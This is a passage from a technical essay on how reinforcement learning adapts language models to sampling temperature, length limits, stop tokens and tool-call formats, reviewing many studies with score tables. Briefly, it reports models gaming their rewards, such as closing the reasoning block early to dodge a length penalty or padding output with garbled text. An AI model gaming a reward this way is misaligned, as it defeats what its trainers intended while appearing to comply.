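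Sampling doesn't remove every loop either. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B's looping rate when assessing 200 stories fell from 14.5% under greedy decoding to 4.5% at temperature 1. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that loops of digits persisted at temperature 1, and that most of the closed commercial models it tested were prone to them as well. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* found no loops when Qwen3-4B wrote prose at its default settings, but 21% of its outputs looped when the prompt asked for structured text. A decoder can therefore greatly change how often loops occur without being their source.

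### The share that belongs to reinforcement learning

One of the two Phi-4 models is the other after some further reinforcement learning, and their looping rates under greedy decoding were nearly the same, at 43% and 45%. This is only one pair, and the reinforcement learning was light, so a longer run might have had more effect.

Reinforcement learning played a much larger part in training QwQ-32B. If such training made weights dependent on random sampling, this model should loop often under greedy decoding, but it looped least of the nine. Size can't fully explain this result, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is equally large and looped in 37% of its answers. The two models differ in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning reduces looping, but it does make reinforcement learning an unlikely cause of the loops.

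A better test would compare sampled and greedy scores before and after the same training. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report the necessary scores in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, a study of how to choose training problems. They applied GRPO, with rollouts at temperature 0.7, to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a version of the same model that DeepSeek had trained by distillation. The averages below are taken over six mathematics benchmarks and, for the trained models, also over the ten ways of choosing problems from one shared pool that they tried on both models.

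| Model | Sampled at temperature 0.6 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before reinforcement learning | 19.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after | 39.9% | 40.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before reinforcement learning | 53.6% | 38.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after | 57.1% | 43.2% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the first model's score, and greedy decoding remained slightly better than sampling even though every training rollout was sampled. The distilled model scored higher with sampling than with greedy decoding, by 14.9 points before reinforcement learning and 13.9 after it. Its greedy tests had a shorter length limit, which probably accounts for some of the gap but is much less likely to explain why the gap existed before reinforcement learning and barely changed. Distillation seems to have created most of this model's dependence on sampling.

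Reinforcement learning can still reduce looping if the reward favors useful steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counted loops on the 2025 AIME under a much broader definition that includes any answer with more than 20 phrases of self-correction. Before reinforcement learning, 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers counted as loops. One reward scheme lowered this to 48.1% and another to 26.5%.

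Developers can also address loops by changing the weights and leaving the decoder as it is. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, describes a short stage of preference training against loops, just before reinforcement learning. The developers used the same procedure on all six models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The report cites an analysis by the company Liquid AI that blames loops partly on overtrained tokens such as "Wait", and also on low temperature and the way repeated text makes further repetition more likely. Temperature is the only one of these causes that is a decoder setting.

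Performance can also collapse under greedy decoding without any loop. *Scrouting* (2026) describes an agent trained to search code for the files relevant to a programming task. On 450 tasks, it scored 0.110 under greedy decoding and 0.306 with a single draw at temperature 0.9. The greedy agent reported a result on only 21% of tasks, compared with 72% for the sampled one, although the results it did report were somewhat better. This might be a real case of weights fitted to a sampler, but confirming it would require testing the agent before its training too, as the distilled model's history shows.

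### Ordinary variation

Most changes in sampling settings do far less damage than greedy decoding does to a distilled model, and chance variation is easy to mistake for an effect. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, several of them trained with reinforcement learning. When they changed only the random seed, which determines the decoder's random draws, scores on small benchmarks had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

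Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p in the same way changed it by up to 8 points, as did running one of the models on different hardware. Higher temperatures tended to give the best peak scores but less stable results.

Temperature may not account for all of the 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged AIME scores over ten seeds at each setting. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 2. The best and worst of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 6.5 points even if temperature had no effect. A difference of a few points between two settings is therefore weak evidence of an effect. A collapse is easier to recognize because answers repeat or never finish, whereas ordinary variation only slightly changes how many complete answers are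 right.

Changing the sampling temperature after reinforcement learning often produces only ordinary variation in a model's scores, at least over the middle of the temperature range. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a trained version of Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded. The model solved 58.3% at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO-trained model's single-answer score on a question-answering test stayed at 0.735 when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.5.

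This stability may itself be an effect of reinforcement learning. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so changing the temperature has less effect. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that coding models tolerated increasingly high temperatures as reinforcement learning progressed. The earlier example of an answer with 1,000 chances to fail would predict roughly this, because when training makes the right tokens more probable relative to the others, raising the temperature is less likely to cause an error. In these cases, fitting the weights to a sampler made the model less sensitive to the sampler's settings, so a close fit doesn't necessarily make a model fragile.

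*3DCodeBench* (2026), a test in which models write code to build three-dimensional objects, ran Google's Gemini 3 models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The largest, Gemini 3 Pro, performed about equally well from 0 to 1.5. Above 1.5, its score fell by roughly 10 points on tasks that began from text and 18 on those that began from an image. The smallest, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7 and got worse above 1. At temperature 0, its reasoning grew to about 63,000 tokens per task. Google hasn't published the temperatures it used in training, so these results can't show whether the models do best near their training temperatures.

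### The missing experiment

To test adaptation to temperature properly, researchers would train copies of one model at different rollout temperatures and then test each copy at all of them. Write S(a, b) for the score of a model trained at temperature a and tested at b. For temperatures of 0.6 and 1, the advantage of matching is

M = [S(0.6, 0.6) − S(1, 0.6)] − [S(0.6, 1) − S(1, 1)]

Some training temperatures produce better models in general, and some test temperatures improve every model's results. Both effects cancel in this formula, so M is positive only if each model does relatively better at the temperature it was trained at.

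As of 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested what happens when a reasoning model's sampling settings change after training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) is the closest full-sized study. Its developers ran a stage of mathematical reinforcement learning at three temperatures, starting each run from the same model with seven billion weights, and tested the resulting models at a temperature of 0.6.

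| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Coding test, version 5 | Coding test, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

The model whose training temperature matched the test came last on all four benchmarks. According to the developers, sampling at 0.6 gave too little variety for the model to discover better solutions, while sampling at 1 lowered the early rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly found that training at lower temperatures produced worse coding models, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that higher temperatures worked better both early and late in a long run. Within the range these studies cover, temperature's effect on what a model learns appears to outweigh any benefit from matching the training and test temperatures.

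This still doesn't show that M is zero. The AceReason results give only the first bracket of the formula, which is −0.7 points on the 2024 AIME and −4.3 on the 2025 one. If the model trained at 0.6 fell even further behind when tested at 1, M would be positive even though that model did poorly here. The developers did test the original model at all three temperatures, and its score on the 2024 AIME varied by less than a point. Testing the three trained models in the same way would have supplied the missing scores without any further training.

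*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) comes closer to the full design. It trained small networks at several rollout temperatures to work out whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, then tested them both greedily and at temperature 1. When the training data was noisy, high rollout temperatures were more likely to stop the network from learning. But two test settings on a task this simple can't show how closely a large reasoning model fits its sampler.

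### What makers recommend and what users can change

The temperatures that developers recommend mostly reflect what worked in tests, so they don't reliably show which settings the weights have adapted to. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), partly to encourage varied reasoning and partly to avoid loops. Pipis and colleagues note that the advice for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B explicitly mentions looping. Wang and colleagues showed in their survey that many recommendations differ from the usual training settings. The AceReason developers deliberately trained and tested at different temperatures, because 0.85 was best for learning and 0.6 gave the best average scores afterwards.

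On some leading commercial models, users can no longer change these settings. In 2025, Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. In April 2026, the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same removal for Claude 5 Sonnet. OpenRouter ignores the settings instead of returning an error. Users instead choose an effort level, which affects how much the model reasons.

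Google made a similar change more gradually. On its developer site, it recommended the default temperature of 1 for Gemini 3 and warned that lower values might impair reasoning. A programmer disputed this in *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, saying that at 1 the model made many unrequested changes to code. By July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignored temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide.

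A company may remove a sampling setting because users often choose it badly or because it wants freedom to alter the decoder later, so the removal doesn't show that these models would fail with any other decoder. Gemini 3 Pro's steady results at temperatures from 0 to 1.5 also suggest that a strong model can tolerate a wide range. Without the setting, outsiders can't run even the testing stage of the crossed experiment on these models, so only their developers can find out how much the weights depend on the decoder.

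## How models learn when to stop, and what a changed limit does

An answer stuck in a loop ends only when the control code cuts it off at a length limit. Most other answers end when the model produces a stop token, and reinforcement learning affects when that happens. Although the control code imposes the cut-off, being cut off can affect the reward and so change the model's weights.

### Stopping as an action

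*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats reasoning as a decision process in which every token is an action and the length limit is the number of actions the model can take. Stop tokens are among these actions. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the two that reasoning models usually have: an end-of-thinking marker, which closes the reasoning, and an end-of-sequence token, which closes the final answer. Agents also pause at stop strings that trigger tools.

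Training adjusts a stop token's logit by the same formula as any other token's. When an answer fails, training pushes the stop token's logit up at every position where the decoder sampled a different token, in proportion to the stop token's probability there. With an advantage of −0.58 and a temperature of 1, the upward push is 0.058 for a stop token with a probability of 10%, but only 0.000058 for one with a probability of 0.01%. A cut-off answer also contains no final stop token to reinforce, so a model that almost never stops learns little about stopping from its failures.

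The reward also has to require a proper ending. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning in models of up to a trillion weights, compared two format rules on a smaller model. One required only tags around the model's reasoning. Under this rule, the model gave its answer and then added garbled text without stopping properly, so its outputs quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. The other rule gave credit only to outputs that ended with the end-of-sequence token, which prevented the problem.

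After further training, a model can lose the habit of closing its reasoning but still end its output. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes this in Olmo-3-7B, an open reasoning model, after fine-tuning without reasoning traces. On grade-school mathematics, 55.1% of its answers contained unfinished reasoning, but only 0.4% reached the length limit. Nearly all the other unfinished answers stopped partway through the reasoning without closing it.

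### When an answer runs over

Suppose three of the eight attempts in a GRPO group finish with the right answer and the control code cuts off the other five. If a cut-off answer scores zero, each success gets an advantage of 1.29 and each cut-off answer gets −0.77. Training then makes all the tokens in those five answers less probable, including the sound steps of an argument that would have reached the right answer with more tokens.

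*DAPO* (2025), an open system for large-scale reinforcement learning, treats this as noise in the reward. Its developers first dropped cut-off answers from the update, which raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the rule as a multiplier on each answer's contribution, equal to 1 if the answer contains an end-of-sequence token and 0 otherwise. After another change had brought the score to 38%, the DAPO developers added a gradual length penalty, and it rose to 41%. For an answer of n tokens the penalty is

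- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n)/4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480

A correct answer normally earns a reward of 1, but one that is 18,432 tokens long earns only 0.5. Training can therefore favor shorter answers before any reach the limit.

Dropping cut-off answers has the opposite effect on length, because a wrong answer lowers the reward but an endless one does not. In experiments on coding models, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* found that outputs grew faster and settled closer to the limit when the trainer dropped more cut-off answers. Dropping only some was more stable than dropping all or none, and the developers never dropped answers that were wrong or had become repetitive.

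Dropping cut-off answers can also remove the training signal. If the trainer compares only the three finished answers in the group above, all of them are right, so every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run where this happened across most of the data and raising the limit fixed it. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that dropping cut-off runs made a software agent's training collapse, although an earlier project had recommended the practice for stability. The practice seems to work best when few answers exceed the limit.

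Some developers use the limit to shorten reasoning on purpose. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 to answers that are correct and within a set length, and 0 to all others. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trains models to make decisions. Without a length penalty, about a third of one model's answers had not ended by 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth under a penalty that began at 3,072, but the version without a penalty was more accurate. A badly placed penalty can also lead the model to find shortcuts. When *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) penalized only the tokens inside the reasoning block, the model soon learned to close the block early.

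A training limit also affects answers that would have fit easily within it. *Ring-Zero* trained one model with a limit of 16,000 tokens and another with 32,000. The second model's answers were nearly twice as long, on easy problems as well as hard ones, but earned little extra reward. Under a much tighter limit of 3,072 tokens, *PAEC* (2026) found that about a tenth of answers exceeded the limit at the start of training and fewer did later. Learning to fit a tight limit can make a model less capable. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) trained the same robot-control model under three limits, and the 4,000-token version was substantially worse at complex reasoning than the 16,000-token one.

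### How a shorter limit lowers the score

If an unfinished answer counts as wrong, a model's overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. When 80% finish and 90% of those are right, overall accuracy is 72%. If a shorter limit lets only 60% finish, and 90% of those are right, it falls to 54%. The accuracy of finished answers may well rise, because easy problems tend to need less text, but even at 95% overall accuracy would be only 57%. Shortening the limit can't raise overall accuracy above 72%, because cutting text off doesn't make any wrong answer right. It also doesn't change the weights or any token before the cut.

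Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured these quantities for Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of answers finished and 99.0% of those were right, which would give a score of 37.0%. The actual score was 56.9%, because the scoring program searched unfinished answers for a number and found the right one in 31.8% of them. The formula therefore needs another term:

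accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × c

F is the share of answers that finish, a is their accuracy, and c is the accuracy of the answers that do not finish. With the measured values, overall accuracy is Fa + (1 − F)c = 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569.

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 1.4% of answers finished, and the model scored 18.0%. With explicit reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 87.5% at that limit. A larger model from a related family reasoned at greater length, so at 512 tokens only 0.7% of its answers finished and it scored 18.4%, far below the smaller model.

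These large drops in accuracy follow a change to one number in the control code, but they can occur even if the model hasn't adapted to the stop rule. Any model whose answers are longer than the limit will lose accuracy in this way. A falling score is evidence for the integration argument only if the model loses more accuracy than cutting off its answers would explain, or if the point at which it stops turns out to depend on the rule.

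### Forcing the marker and holding it back

The control code can raise c by making the model answer before it reaches the length limit. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called budget forcing. When the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the code inserts the end-of-thinking marker, and the model writes its final answer from the reasoning it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning instead, the code blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and adds "Wait".

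Their model had learned to reason from 1,000 worked examples, without reinforcement learning. Suppressing the marker raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30, and the gains leveled off at about six suppressions. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) concludes that longer reasoning appeared to help mostly because short limits lowered the score. Adding "Wait" made some answers switch back and forth between right and wrong. In repeated tests, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 77.8% with zero, one or two added "Wait"s, and almost none of its answers changed.

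Other attempts to prolong reasoning went worse. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing the model to continue raised its average reasoning length from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy steadily fell. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped a model with 14 billion weights only a little and may have harmed one with 70 billion. This evidence suggests that a model that has stopped by itself usually gains little from being made to continue.

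Inserting the marker early is more useful, especially for models that have trouble stopping. *ThinkBit* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-1.7B and to compressed versions of it, which store their weights at much lower precision. The scores below are on 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Reasoning limit | Original model | Heavily compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, answer forced | 74.2% | 41.4% |
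| 4,000 tokens, answer forced | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| 16,000 tokens, answer forced | 90.0% | 41.4% |
| 32,000 tokens, not forced | 90.2% | 27.8% |

Compression damaged both the model's ability to solve problems and its ability to finish. Forcing the compressed model to answer recovered more than 13 points of accuracy at both 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, but not the rest of the loss. Forcing the original model to answer early only reduced its accuracy.

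*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) found a similar split among seven open models that write code. The researchers chose the best forced limit for each model after seeing the scores. This limit raised one model's average score by almost 20 points, while the larger Qwen models gained little or nothing. Of the answers that used all 32,000 available tokens on reasoning, 94% contained a loop, though the tests used greedy decoding, which probably made loops more common.

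A forced closing marker also appears at a point where the model would not have produced it. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes this problem in an early version of its model. Under short limits, the model made up for lost reasoning by writing longer final answers. It also often produced a second closing marker, which suggests that it was still reasoning after the first. Both problems disappeared after NVIDIA's developers added training examples in which the reasoning broke off after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but the final answer remained. Their control code also waits up to 500 extra tokens for a line break before it inserts the marker. This is a small case of co-adaptation, because the developers trained the weights to handle interruptions and timed the interruptions to fit the model's text.

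### Announced, unannounced and trained-in limits

A limit imposed without notice can change the model's score, but it cannot affect when the model tries to stop. Nothing in the text reveals the limit, so the network computes the same logits up to the cut as it would with no limit.

A limit stated in the prompt can affect when a model stops, but most models need training to follow it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model couldn't reliably count the tokens it had been told to use. Twist and colleagues asked their seven models to reason for at most 8,000 tokens, and the share of answers that went over the limit fell much for only one model, from 36% to 22%.

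Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, made the stated length part of the reward. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

r = 1[correct] − 0.0003 × |target − length|

A correct answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens therefore earns 0.7. They then trained a second version to treat the number as a maximum:

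r = 1[correct] × clip(0.0003 × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, and every 1,000 unused tokens add 0.3, up to a total of 1.

On mathematics problems, average length was within about 3% of the target. Because overlong and overshort answers cancel out in that average, the root-mean-square error was larger, at 18%. In other subjects the average error was 20% to 40%. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 points higher than the model they started from did with budget forcing. Stopping well at a short length evidently involves reasoning differently from the start, which a model can't do if it is cut off without warning.

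Developers have since used the idea in larger models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) adopts both rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens during reasoning to inform the model of its budget. *Ring-Zero* pairs each of three system prompts with a token limit that the training code enforces. On the 2026 AIME, the same weights scored 68.8% in the 4,000-token mode and 90.8% in the 16,000-token mode.

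When a model is told its length limit, the point at which it stops depends much more on the harness putting the right limit in the prompt than on the code that would cut the answer off. Aggarwal and Welleck trained models with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested them with one of about 8,000, and the models still kept roughly to the lengths given in their prompts.

When a model stops depends most on a particular stop rule if the model was trained under a fixed limit that the prompt never mentions. Training on the rewards then encodes in the weights how long an answer can safely be. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the model becomes more accurate within its training limit but benefits less from a longer one. In *The Markovian Thinker*, a model trained in the ordinary way also stopped improving near its training limit when it was given a longer one.

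But the model can keep this timing after the rule is gone. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trained models to solve several problems within a shared limit, such as 5,120 tokens for three problems, so a long answer to one left less room for the others. The models still gave short answers when they later received one problem at a time. Their weights had absorbed the effect of the limit, much as a network's last layer can absorb a temperature.

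## Tool use inside training, and what happens when the tools change form

An agent may pause for tool calls many times in a single rollout, so reinforcement learning can fit the weights to the tools as well as to the decoder and the stop rule. The fit to the tools is easier to test than the other two because developers can change the form of a tool's calls without changing what the tool does.

### One rollout with a search engine

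In an early example, *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with three and seven billion weights to answer questions using a search engine. They prompted the model to reason first, put any search query between two markers, and put its final answer between two others. The decoder samples tokens until it reaches the marker that closes a query, the marker that closes an answer, or the end-of-sequence token. Generation then stops and the harness inspects the text.

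If the text contains a query, the harness extracts it, sends it to the search engine and appends the results between two more markers. The model then continues from the longer text. If the text contains an answer, the rollout ends. If it contains neither, the harness appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. The model didn't write these first-person sentences, but everything it writes next depends on them. A limit on the number of actions ends any rollout that never reaches an answer.

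The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Queries are not rewarded directly, but training still reinforces good ones because they lead to correct answers more often. On seven question sets, the larger model scored 41% higher with this training than with retrieval methods that don't use it, and the smaller model scored 20% higher.

### Why training skips the search results

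The finished rollout is a single sequence that contains both tokens the decoder sampled and tokens from search results. The network can compute a probability for every token, so the training code will apply the policy gradient to the search results too unless it excludes them.

This would go wrong because the search results come from a different distribution. Let e(i) be the probability that the retrieved text has token i at some position, and π(i) the probability that the network gives it there. In a rollout with advantage A, sampled at a temperature of 1, the average push on that token's logit is

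A (e(i) − π(i))

For tokens that the decoder draws, e and π are the same, so the push averages to zero for any constant A. Suppose instead that a retrieved page always contains a certain date, and the network gives that date a probability of 0.01. A success with an advantage of 1.73 would raise the date's logit by 1.71 units, and a failure with an advantage of −0.58 would lower it by 0.57. The network would learn from successes to write search results itself and from failures to avoid text that may well be true, but it would not learn from either what to search for.

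Jin and colleagues therefore multiply each token's contribution by 1 if the model generated it and by 0 if the search engine supplied it. They also leave the retrieved tokens out of the penalty for drifting from a reference model. *R-Search* (2025) uses the same mask but trains on the evidence summaries its model writes after reading the documents, because the decoder sampled those tokens.

### How the tools still affect the weights

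The mask removes search results from the gradient but leaves them in the text that the network reads. Their effect comes through the rewards of the tokens that the model does write. If E(o|a) is the probability that a tool returns the output o after the call a, the average reward for making that call is

R̄(a) = Σ_o E(o|a) R(a, o)

If we treat the whole call as one choice, training changes its logit in proportion to p(a)(R̄(a) − J), where p(a) is the probability of call a, R̄(a) is the average reward when that call is made, and J is the average reward over all calls.

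Suppose a household robot is equally likely to write "Go" or "NavigateTo" to move to a drawer. If the harness accepts only "Go", rollouts that use it might succeed 60% of the time, while those that use "NavigateTo" get an error, lose a turn and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 35%, so training raises the logit of "Go" and lowers that of "NavigateTo", each in proportion to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If the harness accepts both names, both lead to success 60% of the time and neither logit moves. Training can therefore fit the weights to a particular form of call only if the harness treats other forms differently.

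The harness also determines which situations the network practices on. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026), a report on a family of models for agents, counts everything outside the model's own generation as environment, including the code that manages the model's history. After each output, this code may append the tool's result, shorten the history or rewrite it completely. Each output is paired with the text the model saw and used as a separate training example, so the same method works with any harness. But the network learns to act well only on the kinds of text produced by the harnesses used in training.

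### Three harnesses and three sets of tools

In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) varied the harness and the form of the tools separately. They trained on 3,553 tasks and tested on 274 from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a coffee table. The agent acts through 13 tools, and each of three harnesses gives it a different amount of help.

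| Harness | Descriptions of the tools | Added to each observation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | one line each | nothing |
| Middle | one line each | the tools that would work at that moment |
| Rich | preconditions, effects and uses | the same list, plus the object the agent is carrying |

The list of working tools comes from the simulator itself, so outside a simulation it could be expensive or impossible to supply.

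Kim and colleagues also wrote three versions of the tools. Switching between them is an interface shift, because the calls change form but the agent can do exactly the same things.

| Version | Number of tools | How the agent moves to a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | 13 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Regrouped | 5 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

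The prompt always describes the version of the tools in use, so an agent given the regrouped tools has read their names and parameters before it acts.

The models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three and seven billion weights. Kim and colleagues trained them with the original tools for 500 steps, giving 10 points for completing a task and subtracting 0.1 for every invalid action. They used both GRPO and a refinement of it called GiGPO. GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces even the useless steps of a successful attempt. GiGPO also gathers the steps at which different attempts had reached the same situation, and compares the rewards that followed. Tokens in step t of rollout i then receive

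A_i + ω A_i,t

where A_i is the rollout's advantage, A_i,t is the step's advantage within its group, and ω sets how much the second term counts.

### Adding the richer harness afterwards

The percentages below are success rates on the test tasks with the original tools, averaged over three runs.

| Model and method | Sparse in training and test | Rich in training and test | Sparse in training, rich in test |
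|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6% | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0% | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0% | 69.7% | 59.6% |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6% | 82.1% | 67.6% |

The larger model trained with GRPO scored 22.5 points higher when the rich harness was in place during training than when it was added afterwards. For the middle harness, the difference was 20.7 points. With GiGPO, the differences for the same model were only 4.7 points for the rich harness and 3.4 for the middle one.

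Before any training, the rich harness had raised the larger model's success rate from 7.4% to 29.0%, so the model could use the extra information. After GRPO training in the sparse harness, the same information made no difference. For example, the sparse-trained model completed none of the 31 tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, even when the rich harness included the information that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes such a task. The untrained model had completed 18.3% of them.

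The 22.5-point gap partly reflects how much each model learned, not just fit. The model trained in the rich harness completed 86.0% of the lamp tasks, which accounts for almost 10 of the 22.5 points. The sparse-trained model had never learned to do these tasks, even in its own harness.

A richer harness can determine whether training works at all. When Kim and colleagues trained the smaller model only on cleaning, heating and cooling tasks, training in the sparse harness had no effect, and the model completed 1.3% of all test tasks. After GRPO training in the rich harness, it completed 69.7%. This is probably because, before training, the model never succeeded at these tasks in the sparse harness, so there were no successes to reinforce. In the rich harness, it already completed 11.5% of the cleaning tasks, enough for about 62% of groups of eight attempts to contain both a success and a failure.

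Telling whether the model learned more or came to fit its harness more closely would take a crossed test like the one proposed for temperature. The missing score is for the 7B model trained with GRPO in the rich harness and tested in the sparse one. If it were also about 78%, the rich harness would simply have taught the model more. A much lower score would mean each model had come to depend on its own harness.

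Some of the loss is reversible. Kim and colleagues took smaller models trained in the sparse harness and gave them another 100 steps in a richer one, 20% of the original training budget. With GiGPO and the rich harness, success rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, more than half the way to the 82.1% of a model that had used the rich harness from the start. With the middle harness, it rose only from 69.3% to 71.5%, compared with 83.2% for a model that had used that harness from the start. Kim and colleagues did not test whether further training also helps when the tools change.

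### Renamed and regrouped tools

In the tests of changed tools, each model kept the harness it had trained with. The larger model's results were as follows.

| Training | Harness | Original tools | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | sparse | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| None | middle | 16.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
| None | rich | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| GRPO | sparse | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
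| GRPO | middle | 76.2% | 78.2% | 63.6% |
| GRPO | rich | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| GiGPO | sparse | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| GiGPO | middle | 83.0% | 83.0% | 37.8% |
| GiGPO | rich | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

Renaming the tools did little harm to the larger model. The smaller model was less robust, and after GRPO in the sparse harness its success rate fell from 56.0% to 19.7%.

After GRPO in the sparse harness, regrouping the tools cut the larger model's success rate to 2.7%, below the 13.5% it achieved without training. The untrained model did better with the regrouped tools than with the original ones in all three harnesses, so the regrouped tools aren't harder to use in themselves. The trained model's trouble with them must have come from the training.

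Kim and colleagues examined the larger model's calls after GiGPO. With regrouped tools, 81.2% of the sparse-trained model's calls were malformed, and its success rate fell by 47.8 points. If the test kept training's 50-turn limit, this left about nine well-formed calls per task. For the model trained in the rich harness, 95.7% of calls were well-formed, although about a third of these were impossible to carry out at that moment, and its success rate fell by 17.3 points.

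The invalid calls were usually sensible apart from their form. To reach a countertop, the sparse-trained model wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")`, and to reach a dining table it once wrote `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`. Neither matches the original form, `Go(receptacle="countertop 1")`. Training seems to have fixed a general pattern, a function named after an action and followed by its object, more firmly than the exact words. That may be why renaming did so little damage, since "NavigateTo" still fits the pattern. "ReceptacleControl" doesn't fit it, because it takes the action as a parameter.

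The reason the rich harness protected the model is less clear. The middle harness also listed the working tools at every turn, under their new names, yet 75.1% of the GiGPO-trained model's calls in it were still invalid. With GRPO, by contrast, the model trained in the middle harness lost fewer points (12.6) than the one trained in the rich harness (24.9). More information generally helped, but these results don't establish which information mattered.

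Kim and colleagues also found this effect in WebShop, a simulated online store, when they repeated the test with the smaller model and split one general clicking tool into five specialized ones. With GiGPO, success fell from 54.7% to 33.5% in a sparse harness, but only from 65.3% to 61.9% in one that also showed the product options the agent had already chosen.

Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium-sized open models trained for narrow jobs. Their models were also trained with a single set of tools, the condition most likely to make a model fit only those tools. MiniMax has used its training system with hundreds of harnesses and thousands of call formats. When it collects example runs for tasks such as web research, it also varies the harness so that the model won't depend on one layout of tools. This ought to help, but MiniMax doesn't compare the result with a model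 trained on only one layout.

### Invented fields in an edit tool

Much larger models can also have trouble with an unfamiliar call format, though the known case is far milder. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (July 2026) reported that two new Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes misused the edit tool of Pi, a coding harness that Anthropic doesn't make. Older Claude models did not have this problem.

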